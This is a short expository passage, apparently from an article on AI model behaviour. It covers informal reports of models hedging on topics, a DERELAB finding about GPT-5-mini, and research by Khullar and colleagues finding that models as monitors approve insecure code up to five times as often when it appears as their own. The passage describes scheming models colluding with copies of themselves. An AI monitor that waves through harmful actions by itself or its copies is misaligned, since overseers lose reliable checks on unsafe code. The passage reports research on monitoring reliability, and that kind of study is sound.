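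The evidence is informal. One commenter thought developers had probably trained the models to hedge about food safety and military conflicts. Another read the linked conversation with Claude and saw only confusion. The post's author had also told Claude that a paragraph looked as if it had hit a taboo, which may have prompted the analysis that followed. *DERELAB* documents a similar pattern more systematically. GPT-5-mini usually labeled weakening evidence correctly but seldom gave the right new answer.

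The choice of label matters for safety monitoring. Some researchers worry that scheming models, which secretly pursue their own goals, would approve harmful actions by copies of themselves. Khullar and colleagues found that models were up to five times as likely to approve insecure code when it appeared as their own, though these models were very unlikely to be scheming. They conclude that such approvals may not be decisive evidence of scheming, and that a model shown not to be scheming could still give them.
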